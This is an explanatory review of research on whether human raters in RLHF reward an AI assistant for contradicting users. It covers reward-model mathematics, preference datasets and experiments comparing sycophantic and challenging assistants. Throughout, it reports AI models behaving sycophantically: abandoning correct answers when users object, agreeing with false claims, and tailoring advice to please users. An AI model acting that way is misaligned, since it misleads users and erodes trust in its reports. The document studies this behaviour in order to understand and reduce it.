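# Do Human Raters Reward AI Pushback as a Sign of Honesty, Whether or Not It Is Correct?

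## What it would mean for raters to reward pushback

Companies train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, and training then shifts the assistant toward the kind of answer they pick. Researchers have suspected for years that this teaches assistants to agree with users too readily. But raters might also reward an assistant for contradicting its user, even when the user is right, because disagreement can look candid and independent. Testing this takes care, because a rater who picks the disagreeing answer may simply have noticed that it was correct.

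### From a rating to a trained model

A rater is the person who judges a model's responses, sometimes a paid annotator and sometimes an ordinary user voting on a public comparison site. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the job at the AI company Anthropic. Workers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two candidate responses, chose the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued the conversation from there. Two responses to the same prompt, with the winner labeled, form a preference pair, and a collection of these pairs is called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, explains that raters often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale,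 which developers then reduce to a win or loss. The winner may still be incorrect, because it only has to be preferred to the other response.

These ratings track honesty only loosely. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on the better response only about 63% of the time. Raters who check few facts go largely by how honest a response seems, so they could treat disagreement itself as a sign of honesty.

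Developers then train a reward model, a model that predicts which response a rater would choose. It gives each response a score, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores, and only the difference between them matters. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning, and if r₁ is higher by one, response 1 wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data don't record why raters made those choices, so any feature that is more common in winning responses can raise a score, whether or not raters cared about it.

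In the last step, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. An alternative, called best-of-N, draws several responses and keeps the one with the top score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that gentle optimisation makes a model agree more often with false claims when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Their proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but they also tested the prediction on public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. Best-of-N selection made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

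A finished assistant's behavior is not reliable evidence of what raters liked, though, because a model can pick up a habit from its preference data that no rater chose. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user challenged it. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after the preference stage, yet they found no overt example of this behavior in the training data. The more likely cause was the pairing of models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model had written every winning response and a tiny model every losing one, and the large model was 22.5 times as prone to drop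 correct answers. When the researchers trained on that half with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

### Pushback, sycophancy and hedging

Pushback is a response that disputes, corrects or challenges something the user said. A user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and the assistant answers that it is not. That pushback is warranted, because the claim is false. Had the user written that the Earth orbits the Sun and the assistant disputed it, the pushback would have been unwarranted; Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, call strong challenges to valid claims "inappropriate pushback". (Usage varies. Blank and colleagues use "pushback" for the user's objection to the model, which is the reverse.)

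Sycophancy is agreement or flattery where the facts or the situation call for correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a real example in which a user asks GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly names China. When the user doubts this and asks whether it is sure, GPT-4 apologises and changes its answer to India. Flattery can accompany this sort of agreement, but the two are separate, since an assistant can call a user brilliant and still correct their arithmetic. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that they could strengthen or weaken praise inside a model with little effect on how often it agreed with false claims.

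Hedging covers caveats, expressions of uncertainty and refusals to take a definite position. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user asks for the mechanism by which vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that researchers have proposed various theories and that the picture is "complex and still debated". This reply doesn't dispute the user's claim, and it amounts to tacit agreement because it treats a settled question as open. In other cases the evidence may warrant a caveat, and an assistant can also hedge when the user has made no claim. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging, confident language and sycophancy as separate reward-model biases. A rater's preference for cautious answers is therefore not evidence that the rater likes being contradicted.

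### Four cases and three hypotheses

For a factual claim, the user is right or wrong and the response agrees or disagrees. That gives four cases, which Vennemeyer and colleagues set out in a similar grid. Take a user who offers an answer to 18 − 12:

| | Response agrees | Response disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong (says 5) | Sycophantic agreement | Warranted pushback |
| User is right (says 6) | Genuine agreement | Unwarranted pushback |

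Work on sycophancy concentrates on the top row, but a model can improve there by accepting less of what anyone tells it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore included questions that the model first got wrong and the user then answered correctly. The instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to adopt the position of either the user or an outside source described as reliable.

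The same grid separates a rater's possible motives. Suppose a rater sees two responses to each claim, one agreeing and one disagreeing, that are otherwise alike. Three types of rater, each with a single motive, would vote as follows.

| What the rater rewards | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Disagreeing response tends to win | Disagreeing response tends to lose |
| Agreement | Disagreeing response tends to lose | Disagreeing response tends to lose |
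| Pushback as such | Disagreeing response tends to win | Disagreeing response tends to win |

Real raters presumably respond to both correctness and pushback. A rater may care a great deal about correctness and still slightly favor an assistant that stands up to its user. Such a rater would mostly vote against unwarranted pushback, but less firmly than the facts warrant. The pushback hypothesis can therefore be true even if raters don't prefer wrong contradictions to correct answers, and looking only for cases where they do would miss most of the interesting ones.

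### A model with two weights

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula handles mixtures. Let *a* be the weight a rater puts on correctness and *b* the taste for pushback, the bonus a response gets for disagreeing whatever the facts are. When the user is wrong, the disagreeing response has both correctness and disagreement in its favour. When the user is right, it keeps the bonus but correctness counts against it. The gap between the two scores, which is also the log-odds that the disagreeing response wins, is then:

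- user wrong: *b* + *a*
- user right: *b* − *a*

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, so an even contest has log-odds of zero. *b* is positive if raters prefer pushback and negative if they prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, a regression with 23 features of the responses instead of two.

Suppose the disagreeing response wins 70% of the time when the user is wrong and 20% of the time when the user is right. The log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 and ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.39. Half their sum gives *b* ≈ −0.27, and half their difference gives *a* ≈ 1.12, so this rater values correctness and slightly favours agreement. With the same *a* and *b* = 0, the win rates would have been about 75% and 25%, so the preference for agreement lowers each by roughly five percentage points. *b* is negative when the two win rates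 add up to less than 100% and positive when they add up to more. A rater with win rates of 80% and 35% would have *b* ≈ 0.38, a clear preference for pushback, but would still choose the correct response most of the time in both cases. Both rates are needed because data in which the user is always wrong give only the sum *b* + *a*.

Blank and colleagues report both win rates for the OLMo 3 preference data. When only one of two responses endorsed the premise, that response won 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% if it was true. Treating the other response as the disagreeing one gives disagreement win rates of 89.4% and 12.7%, so *a* ≈ 2.03, a strong weight on correctness, and *b* ≈ 0.10, almost no taste for or against pushback. These results tell us little about people, because a rule favouring the larger model's response produced about half of the labels and a GPT model judged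 most of the rest. The response that did not endorse the premise may also have been neutral. In human preference data, the preferred response is on average slightly more agreeable than the other, by a margin that varies between datasets.

The two weights also determine when a rater's taste for agreement or pushback would do damage. In these terms, the result of Shapira and colleagues is that training pushes a model toward agreeing with false claims when *a* + *b* is negative. The rater in the worked example has a sum of 0.85, so training pushes the model toward correction despite the rater's taste for agreement. But *a* depends on both how much a rater cares about correctness and how well they can recognise it, so it can vary from claim to claim. When Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between truthful and sycophantic responses without fact-checking tools, the workers picked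 the truthful one less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Once *a* drops below 0.27, the rater in the example starts to train sycophancy. By the same algebra, a taste for pushback would train a model to contradict correct users wherever *b* exceeds *a*, and that would happen first on claims that raters cannot check.

Inferring raters' motives from *b* is riskier. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Raters who share the belief are trying to reward correctness, but their votes will still show a negative *b*. The researchers conjecture that the problem is worst where the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as Anthropic's workers did. It is just as possible for raters to produce a positive *b* because they assume that users are usually mistaken, without thinking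 disagreement is honest. Showing that raters reward pushback *as a sign of honesty* would require evidence about their reasons as well as their votes.

The model also assumes that *a* is the same size in both rows. Two win rates cannot test this assumption, because one value of *a* and one of *b* will always fit them exactly. If raters recognise true claims more easily than false ones, the difference will show up in *b* as an apparent preference for agreement.

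### Where the model stops applying

The arithmetic works only for claims that are simply right or wrong, and many are neither. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims into seven kinds, and only the valid and invalid ones clearly fit. Unsupported claims, such as "Turmeric cures arthritis", can perhaps be counted as invalid if the response disputes the evidence without asserting the opposite. "Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet" is partly right, so it fits neither column of the grid, and a good response would accept some of it and dispute the rest. On a contested question, such as whether remote work is more productive, there is no agreed correct side for *a* to reward, and a vote may show only the rater's own opinion. The same is true of claims about values or faith. Only the user can check a claim about personal experience, such as "My boss yelled at me today", so a rater's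 dislike of seeing an assistant dispute it is little evidence of a bias toward agreement.

Responses also vary by degree. The same researchers use a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, with clarifying questions and neutral replies in between. A rater could easily like a gentle correction and dislike a blunt one, and then no single value of *b* would describe how that rater responds to pushback.

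Raters may also be responding to other features of the responses. A correction usually needs an explanation, so it may be longer or formatted as a list. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a popular preference dataset and found that when only one response had a list-like structure, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In log-odds, that is about 0.64, more than twice the preference for agreement in the worked example. If disagreeing responses are more often structured, the advantage of structure will look like a preference for pushback.

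To address this, they built pairs of responses in which a language model had rewritten one response to exaggerate a single feature and changed as little else as possible. On 100 such pairs about users' opinions, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, which is a good reason not to use them in place of human raters on this question.

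## How people rate assistants that challenge them

In several experiments, people have talked to assistants that challenged them and assistants that agreed with them. Most participants preferred the agreeable assistant, and on the whole they trusted it more too. Disagreement is some evidence that an adviser isn't a flatterer, because flatterers rarely disagree. If raters reasoned this way about AI, they would judge a challenging assistant more honest than an agreeable one, even when they enjoyed talking to it less.

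### Why disagreement can look honest

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how strong the argument can be. Suppose honest advisers and flatterers are equally common, and that an honest adviser disagrees with a client 40% of the time and a flatterer only 5%. Of 100 honest advisers, 40 would dispute a given claim. Of 100 flatterers, 5 would. A client who meets with disagreement can therefore put the chance that the adviser is honest at 40 in 45:

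P(honest | disagrees) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Before the adviser spoke, the chance was 50%. If the adviser had agreed, it would have fallen to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%.

These rates are invented, and the answer changes a lot if other kinds of adviser exist. Suppose there is also a contrarian, who disagrees 90% of the time whatever the merits, and all three types are equally common. One disagreement then leaves the chance of honesty at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.90), or about 30%. This is slightly lower than the 33% the client started with, so disagreement is now weak evidence against honesty. Disagreement counts in an adviser's favor only if honest advisers disagree more often than the rest do on average. With these rates, contrarians must make up less than about 41% of the advisers who are not honest.

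A longer conversation helps the client tell the three apart. If each reply is an independent draw, the chances work out as follows:

| What the adviser has done | Honest | Flatterer | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Agreed once | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Disagreed once | 30% | 4% | 67% |
| Disagreed three times running | 8% | under 1% | 92% |
| Agreed twice and disagreed twice | 85% | 3% | 12% |

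An adviser who objects only some of the time looks far more honest than one who always objects. Some of the experiments below used an assistant with standing instructions to challenge the user, and participants could reasonably have taken it for a contrarian.

The calculation so far covers only whether advisers say what they really think, and a sincere adviser can still be wrong. Suppose honest advisers dispute 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, which averages 40% if half of all claims are wrong, while flatterers dispute 5% of either. If the two types are equally common, a client who knows that a disputed claim was right can still put the chance that the adviser is honest at 10 in 15, or 67%. If the claim was wrong, the chance is 70 in 75, or 93%. Mistaken pushback can therefore still be evidence of sincerity, which would give even a rater who cares mostly about correctness some reason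 to favor pushback.

Clients usually think they are right, though they seldom know it, so an adviser who disagrees looks more sincere but less able. Imagine a client who is 90% sure of a claim. Competent advisers always judge such claims correctly, incompetent ones are right half the time, and the two are equally common. Disagreement then cuts the chance that the adviser is competent from 50% to about 17%, while agreement raises it to about 64%. When the objection comes from a machine, people may not think about sincerity at all. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an interview published by the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments that a researcher conducted with Silvia Dello Russo. When events had gone as people expected, they tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions from an AI, often because they assumed it was malfunctioning.

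The argument also works only if the client already suspects flattery. Someone who starts out 98% sure that an adviser is honest, with flattery as the only alternative, becomes 99.7% sure after a disagreement, which is too small a change to be worth rewarding. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze a user who is this trusting. The user states a hypothesis, the assistant supplies examples that fit it, and the user treats them as an unbiased sample of the world. The user grows more confident with each example without getting closer to the truth.

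Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many other rules fit the first set, such as "increases by two". Among participants whose chatbot supplied random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an unmodified GPT-5.1 and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess. The study did not ask whether the chatbot seemed honest. But when a chatbot agrees by choosing examples that fit a user's guess, the agreement is hard to recognize, and a user who doesn't recognize it has little reason to value an assistant that objects.

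### Earlier research on human critics

Psychologists have found versions of this inference in how people judge each other. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile gave participants excerpts from real positive and negative book reviews. Participants judged the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, but less likeable. They saw the negative reviewers as more intelligent even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better.

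People who suggest that criticism impresses often have Amabile's result in mind, but it concerns how intelligent a critic seems, which is different from how sincere they seem. Her participants were also judging reviews of somebody else's book. A paid annotator comparing two replies to a stranger's message is in much the same position. A user voting on replies to their own message is closer to the book's author and may take the criticism differently. In all the AI experiments described below, the assistant agreed with or challenged the rater, so these experiments are better evidence about users than about annotators.

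Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied a question closer to honesty in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). They tested how listeners respond when a speaker takes an unexpected position, such as a politician arguing for environmental protection to a pro-business audience. Listeners who know the audience is pro-business expect the politician to say what that audience wants to hear. When the speech went against that expectation, participants judged the speaker less biased and were more open to persuasion.

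The experiment supports the reasoning behind the honesty argument, but its participants knew what the speaker stood to gain by pleasing the audience. An assistant that contradicts its user might earn the same credit from someone who knows that training rewards agreement and that companies want users to come back. Without that knowledge, a user has no particular reason to expect agreement, so the reasoning would not apply.

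### Which assistant people like and choose

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between assistants that did and did not challenge them. In the last of its five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had a short conversation about it with each of three assistants. The sycophantic assistant affirmed their views, the neutral one laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format, and participants saw them only as Models A, B and C, in random order.

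When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. This preference did not vary detectably with the topic or the order of the conversations. The other 45.4%, a sizeable minority, were split between the neutral and challenging assistants.

Participants who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say they did so because it understood them best. They also mentioned ease of conversation more often than those who chose the challenging assistant. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

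This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that some people take challenge as a sign of honesty, though it is indirect. Objectivity only overlaps with honesty, and comparing groups that chose different assistants doesn't show how many people saw the challenging one as objective. Some may have thought it the most objective of the three but still picked the one that made them feel understood. Others may have picked a favorite first and found a respectable reason afterwards. The participants' situations were also personal, and the researchers did not vary whether the assistant's advice was correct.

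People did not tire of affirmation over time. In another of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where uncritical approval could do harm. Compared with users of the other two assistants, users of the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and more strongly intended to follow the advice. They also felt better understood from the start, and that feeling grew over the three weeks.

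Raters seem to have valued support more than information. A separate study of 391 people compared only the sycophantic and neutral assistants. It reports the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on validation and recognition of strengths (0.73), on understanding and care (0.54) and on giving people confidence about what to do next (0.39). The gap for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Raters may prefer an agreeable assistant without believing they learned more from it.

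In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), described in Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 participants each discussed a romantic or other relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default state. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thinking further. The default model resembled the validating chatbot on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

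The measures Lee describes do not include honesty, and advice on a relationship problem can't be checked against a correct answer. The split suggests that a rater's vote could depend on the question, since asking which conversation they enjoyed would favor a different chatbot than asking which one taught them something. Anthropic's early workers, who had to pick the more helpful and honest response, faced a question somewhere between the two. Participants who felt they had learned something had not necessarily done so, and the challenging chatbot may have drawn longer replies partly because participants were defending themselves.

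Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a less combative alternative to the agreeable assistant. They wrote instructions for three personas and ran them on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, along with a default version that had no persona at all:

- The *objective* persona put accuracy first. Its instructions were to correct errors directly, to keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it, and to be respectful while skipping unnecessary praise.
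- The *soft-sycophantic* persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently.
- The *hard-sycophantic* persona backed down whenever the user objected and never told users they were wrong.

Each of 200 participants used one of these four versions to discuss three policy questions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the conversations on five-point scales. The objective persona scored lowest on respect and satisfaction, significantly below each of the other three. It averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the default on these measures.

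That last result makes sense given how agreeable the default assistant already was. On three sets of test questions with two possible answers, it gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72–80% of the time. Making it more flattering did not detectably raise approval, but making it less flattering lowered approval considerably.

Disagreement may not have been the only reason. The objective persona was also instructed to be brief and leave out praise, so participants could have disliked its manner. Naveed and Fain say their design cannot separate the effects of disagreement and manner. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone, and a majority still preferred the sycophantic one, which makes it less likely that manner explains everything. Even so, an assistant that affirms people tends to seem warmer than one that questions them, whatever its instructions.

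A second group of 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on two emails they had drafted. Those with the objective persona, which gave franker feedback, lengthened their drafts by about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic persona. A language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly. The ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust all come from the opinion discussions, not from this email task.

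### Trust and perceived honesty

These results are consistent with Amabile's study, in which participants admired critics without liking them. People's dislike of a challenging assistant would be compatible with the honesty argument if they trusted it more, but in most of these experiments they trusted it less.

Naveed and Fain asked participants whether they trusted the assistant's information and reasoning. The objective persona averaged 3.73 out of 5 and the default 4.26. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.52 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.78. This was the only significant difference in trust, so participants did not clearly trust the objective persona less than the two sycophantic ones, but they also did not give it higher trust ratings for its candor.

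The objective persona deserved more trust in one respect, because it was more accurate under pressure from a user. Naveed and Fain tested all four versions on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, while a simulated user argued repeatedly for a different answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% correct, the default with 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona with 8.7%. On general knowledge questions without user pressure, all four scored 53–54%. The participants never saw these tests. They discussed policy questions on which reasonable people differ and had no chance to see the default give in on a factual question, so it would be wrong to conclude that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

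Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they wanted from AI. But people can want a truthful assistant and still fail to recognize one, particularly if it makes them less sure of themselves. Participants' confidence in their own opinion dropped in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the default.

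In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK stated their views and then discussed one of five topics with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included space exploration, animal research and higher taxes on the rich. The researchers had randomly instructed the assistant to argue for or against the proposition, so whether it agreed with a participant was largely a matter of chance.

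In Eder and colleagues' study, people gave higher ratings to an assistant that shared their opinion on every scale: trust, competence, warmth, persuasiveness and satisfaction. The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in alignment was associated with about 0.22 standard deviations more trust, 0.19 more perceived competence and 0.16 more satisfaction. The effect on trust was, if anything, larger than the effect on satisfaction, which fits poorly with the idea that people dislike an assistant that disagrees with them but credit it with honesty. This study also asked about matters of opinion, so it did not vary correctness.

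In a single short conversation, a participant has almost no way to tell whether an assistant that agrees with them is flattering them or has a fixed opinion that happens to match theirs. To find out, they would have to see the same assistant respond to someone with the opposite view, or change sides themselves and see whether it followed. Many ratings of real assistants come from people who have seen only one short conversation.

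Participants judged the agreeing assistant more persuasive, but their own opinions moved further toward the assistant's position when it had argued against them. Part of this difference could be a statistical artifact, since people with strong views often give slightly milder answers when asked again. The disagreeing assistant's arguments may also have changed participants' minds without them crediting it, so that they still rated it lower.

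Two other teams found that people enjoyed an assistant more and thought better of its judgment when it agreed with them. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the assistant again. In experiments on interpersonal conflicts, later published in *Science* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that participants placed more trust in sycophantic models, which took their side, and rated them as *less* biased.

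Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, seem to have seen challenge as objective. But the preference for objective advice appeared among those who had already chosen the challenging assistant, whereas Cheng and colleagues' finding is about participants in general. Most users may regard an assistant that agrees with them as fair because they think their own view is fair, while a minority seeks out disagreement. Not every experiment links agreement to trust. Naveed and Fain cite other work in which the effect of agreement depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed it.

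Only one of these studies directly asked participants whether the adviser was honest. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who received advice then rated how much the adviser had agreed with them and reassured them, which the researchers call perceived sycophancy. They also rated the adviser's trustworthiness on four statements, including "The advisor was honest."

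People who saw their adviser as more sycophantic also saw it as more trustworthy. The correlation was 0.22 for AI advisers and 0.38 for human ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were also less likely to believe that the adviser had tried to manipulate them, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.40. This is the opposite of what the honesty argument predicts, since suspicion of manipulation is the closest thing in the study to suspicion of insincerity.

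The evidence has several weak points. Maier and colleagues averaged the honesty item with three others, about competence, loyalty and giving one's best answer, and did not report it separately. Their sycophancy measure captures agreement, which can be sincere. Participants who enjoyed the conversation might also have given high ratings on every item. Most importantly, there was almost no pushback to rate. In transcripts coded by a language model, 87% of AI advisers affirmed the participant's plans and none challenged them outright, while 3% of human advisers did. The correlations therefore compare degrees of agreement and are weak evidence of how people respond to a real objection. The study also can't show whether the correctness of pushback matters, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

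An assistant's perceived trustworthiness can have little to do with its independent judgment. When Maier and colleagues asked the study's model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it named a figure, it recommended an average donation of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The researchers attribute the difference to the model accommodating the user's perspective. Participants, who could not have known what the model would have recommended without them, rated its trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for human advisers.

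### When the adviser is right or wrong

All of these experiments concern opinions or personal decisions, so they cannot show whether raters dislike pushback in general or only mistaken pushback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, although they were studying persuasion and trust.

The participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with one correct and one incorrect option. They got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

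The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. An accurate adviser confirmed the correct answers and corrected the mistakes, a consistently wrong adviser disputed the correct answers and endorsed the mistakes, and a third type was right half the time. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and participants then rated it.

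This design includes all four combinations of a right or wrong user and an agreeing or disagreeing assistant. But participants gave one overall rating after all five conversations, so we can't tell how much each agreement or disagreement affected it. Every assistant also disagreed equally often, so the ratings can be used to measure how much people care about correctness, but not whether they like pushback itself.

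Students cared about correctness when they could see it. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. On a seven-point scale of how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life, they gave the accurate adviser 4.1, the mixed one 3.9 and the consistently wrong one 2.5. They also found the wrong adviser less likeable. In the second experiment, 128 students received no such feedback. Their ratings, in the same order, were 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the final conversation, these students adopted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time, regardless of how accurate it had been.

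People who rate AI responses are usually in the same position as the students without feedback. They see the answer and the argument for it, and nobody tells them afterwards who was right. Those students estimated that the accurate adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but this barely affected how much they relied on it.

Jones and colleagues also asked participants whether any false statements had been honest mistakes or the result of instructions to mislead, a question that separates correctness from sincerity. Participants hardly distinguished the two. When given feedback, they rated the consistently wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for making errors and 5.9 for deliberate deception, and the accurate adviser 4.3 and 4.2. Learning that an adviser had been wrong also made people more suspicious of its motives. If people who rate AI assistants do the same, they might credit an assistant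 with candor when they believe its pushback is correct, and withdraw that credit when they find out it was mistaken.

But participants often gave in to unwarranted pushback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants in the first two experiments gave up a wrong answer 84% of the time when the adviser disputed it, and a right answer 57% of the time, even though these right answers were among those they had felt surest about. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Without feedback, 48% of participants gave in to an adviser that had been wrong in every earlier conversation, and 38% gave in to one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance.

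The third experiment suggests that the AI's arguments persuaded people more than the mere fact that it disagreed with them. Some of the 420 participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from the AI naming the supposedly correct answer. This message won them over 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a full conversation. If people took disagreement itself as a strong sign that an adviser was worth listening to, the one-line message should have done better. Across the experiments, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, which conflicts with the Bayesian argument's assumption that flatterers and honest critics are distinct. None of these percentages measures a preference for pushback, because adopting an adviser's answer is different from rating the adviser as honest.

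The fourth experiment is unusual in measuring sincerity separately from truth. This time, some of the advisers were human participants who had answered the questions themselves before being told which side to argue. On the final question, they persuaded their listener 50% of the time when defending their original answer and 48% of the time when arguing against it. Truth made a bigger difference, as they succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. Listeners seem to have responded to the quality of the case and given no bonus for sincerity. However, false claims succeeded 26% of the time when the adviser had originally rejected them, compared with 43% when they matched the adviser's original answer. An adviser's first answer is only a rough guide to sincerity, since people can change their minds as they argue.

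None of these studies asks people to judge the assistant's honesty in all four cases, where it agrees or disagrees with them and they are right or wrong. The design of Jones and colleagues could do this with only modest changes. Participants could rate the adviser's honesty, competence and likability separately after each conversation, before learning the answer. If they rated disagreement as more honest than agreement both when they had been right and when they had been wrong, that would be direct evidence that people read pushback as a sign of honesty. Asking them to choose between the advisers would then show whether they reward it.

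## What human preference data rewards when a user makes a claim

Preference datasets record far more human choices than any of these experiments. Most omit the raters' reasons, but they can still show whether disagreeing responses win more often than their correctness would justify. Researchers have found little sign of this in the datasets they have examined. Raters slightly favor agreement, and a response that strongly disputes a correct claim usually loses.

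### A regression on Anthropic's early data

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of choices that Anthropic's early crowdworkers made between pairs of AI responses. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and tried to predict, from the features of the two responses, which one the crowdworker had chosen.

1. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, suggested features on which responses might differ. The researchers combined the overlapping ones and kept 24, including truthfulness, politeness, conciseness and agreement with the user's views.
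2. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on every feature. Response A scored +1 if it had more of the feature than response B, −1 if it had less and 0 if the two were about equal.
3. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted scores to get the log-odds that A wins.
4. They assumed in advance that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so that only features with real support in the data would end up with sizeable weights.

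In symbols, with φ for a feature's score and α for its weight:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

If response A agrees with the user more than response B does but is less truthful, and they are otherwise equal, the log-odds that A wins are the weight on agreement minus the weight on truthfulness. Two of the 24 features concerned agreement, one with views the user stated and one with views the user implied. The regression could not reliably separate their effects, so the researchers combined them in the results.

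The regression predicted which response raters preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the regression's features captured most of what a large model could learn about these raters.

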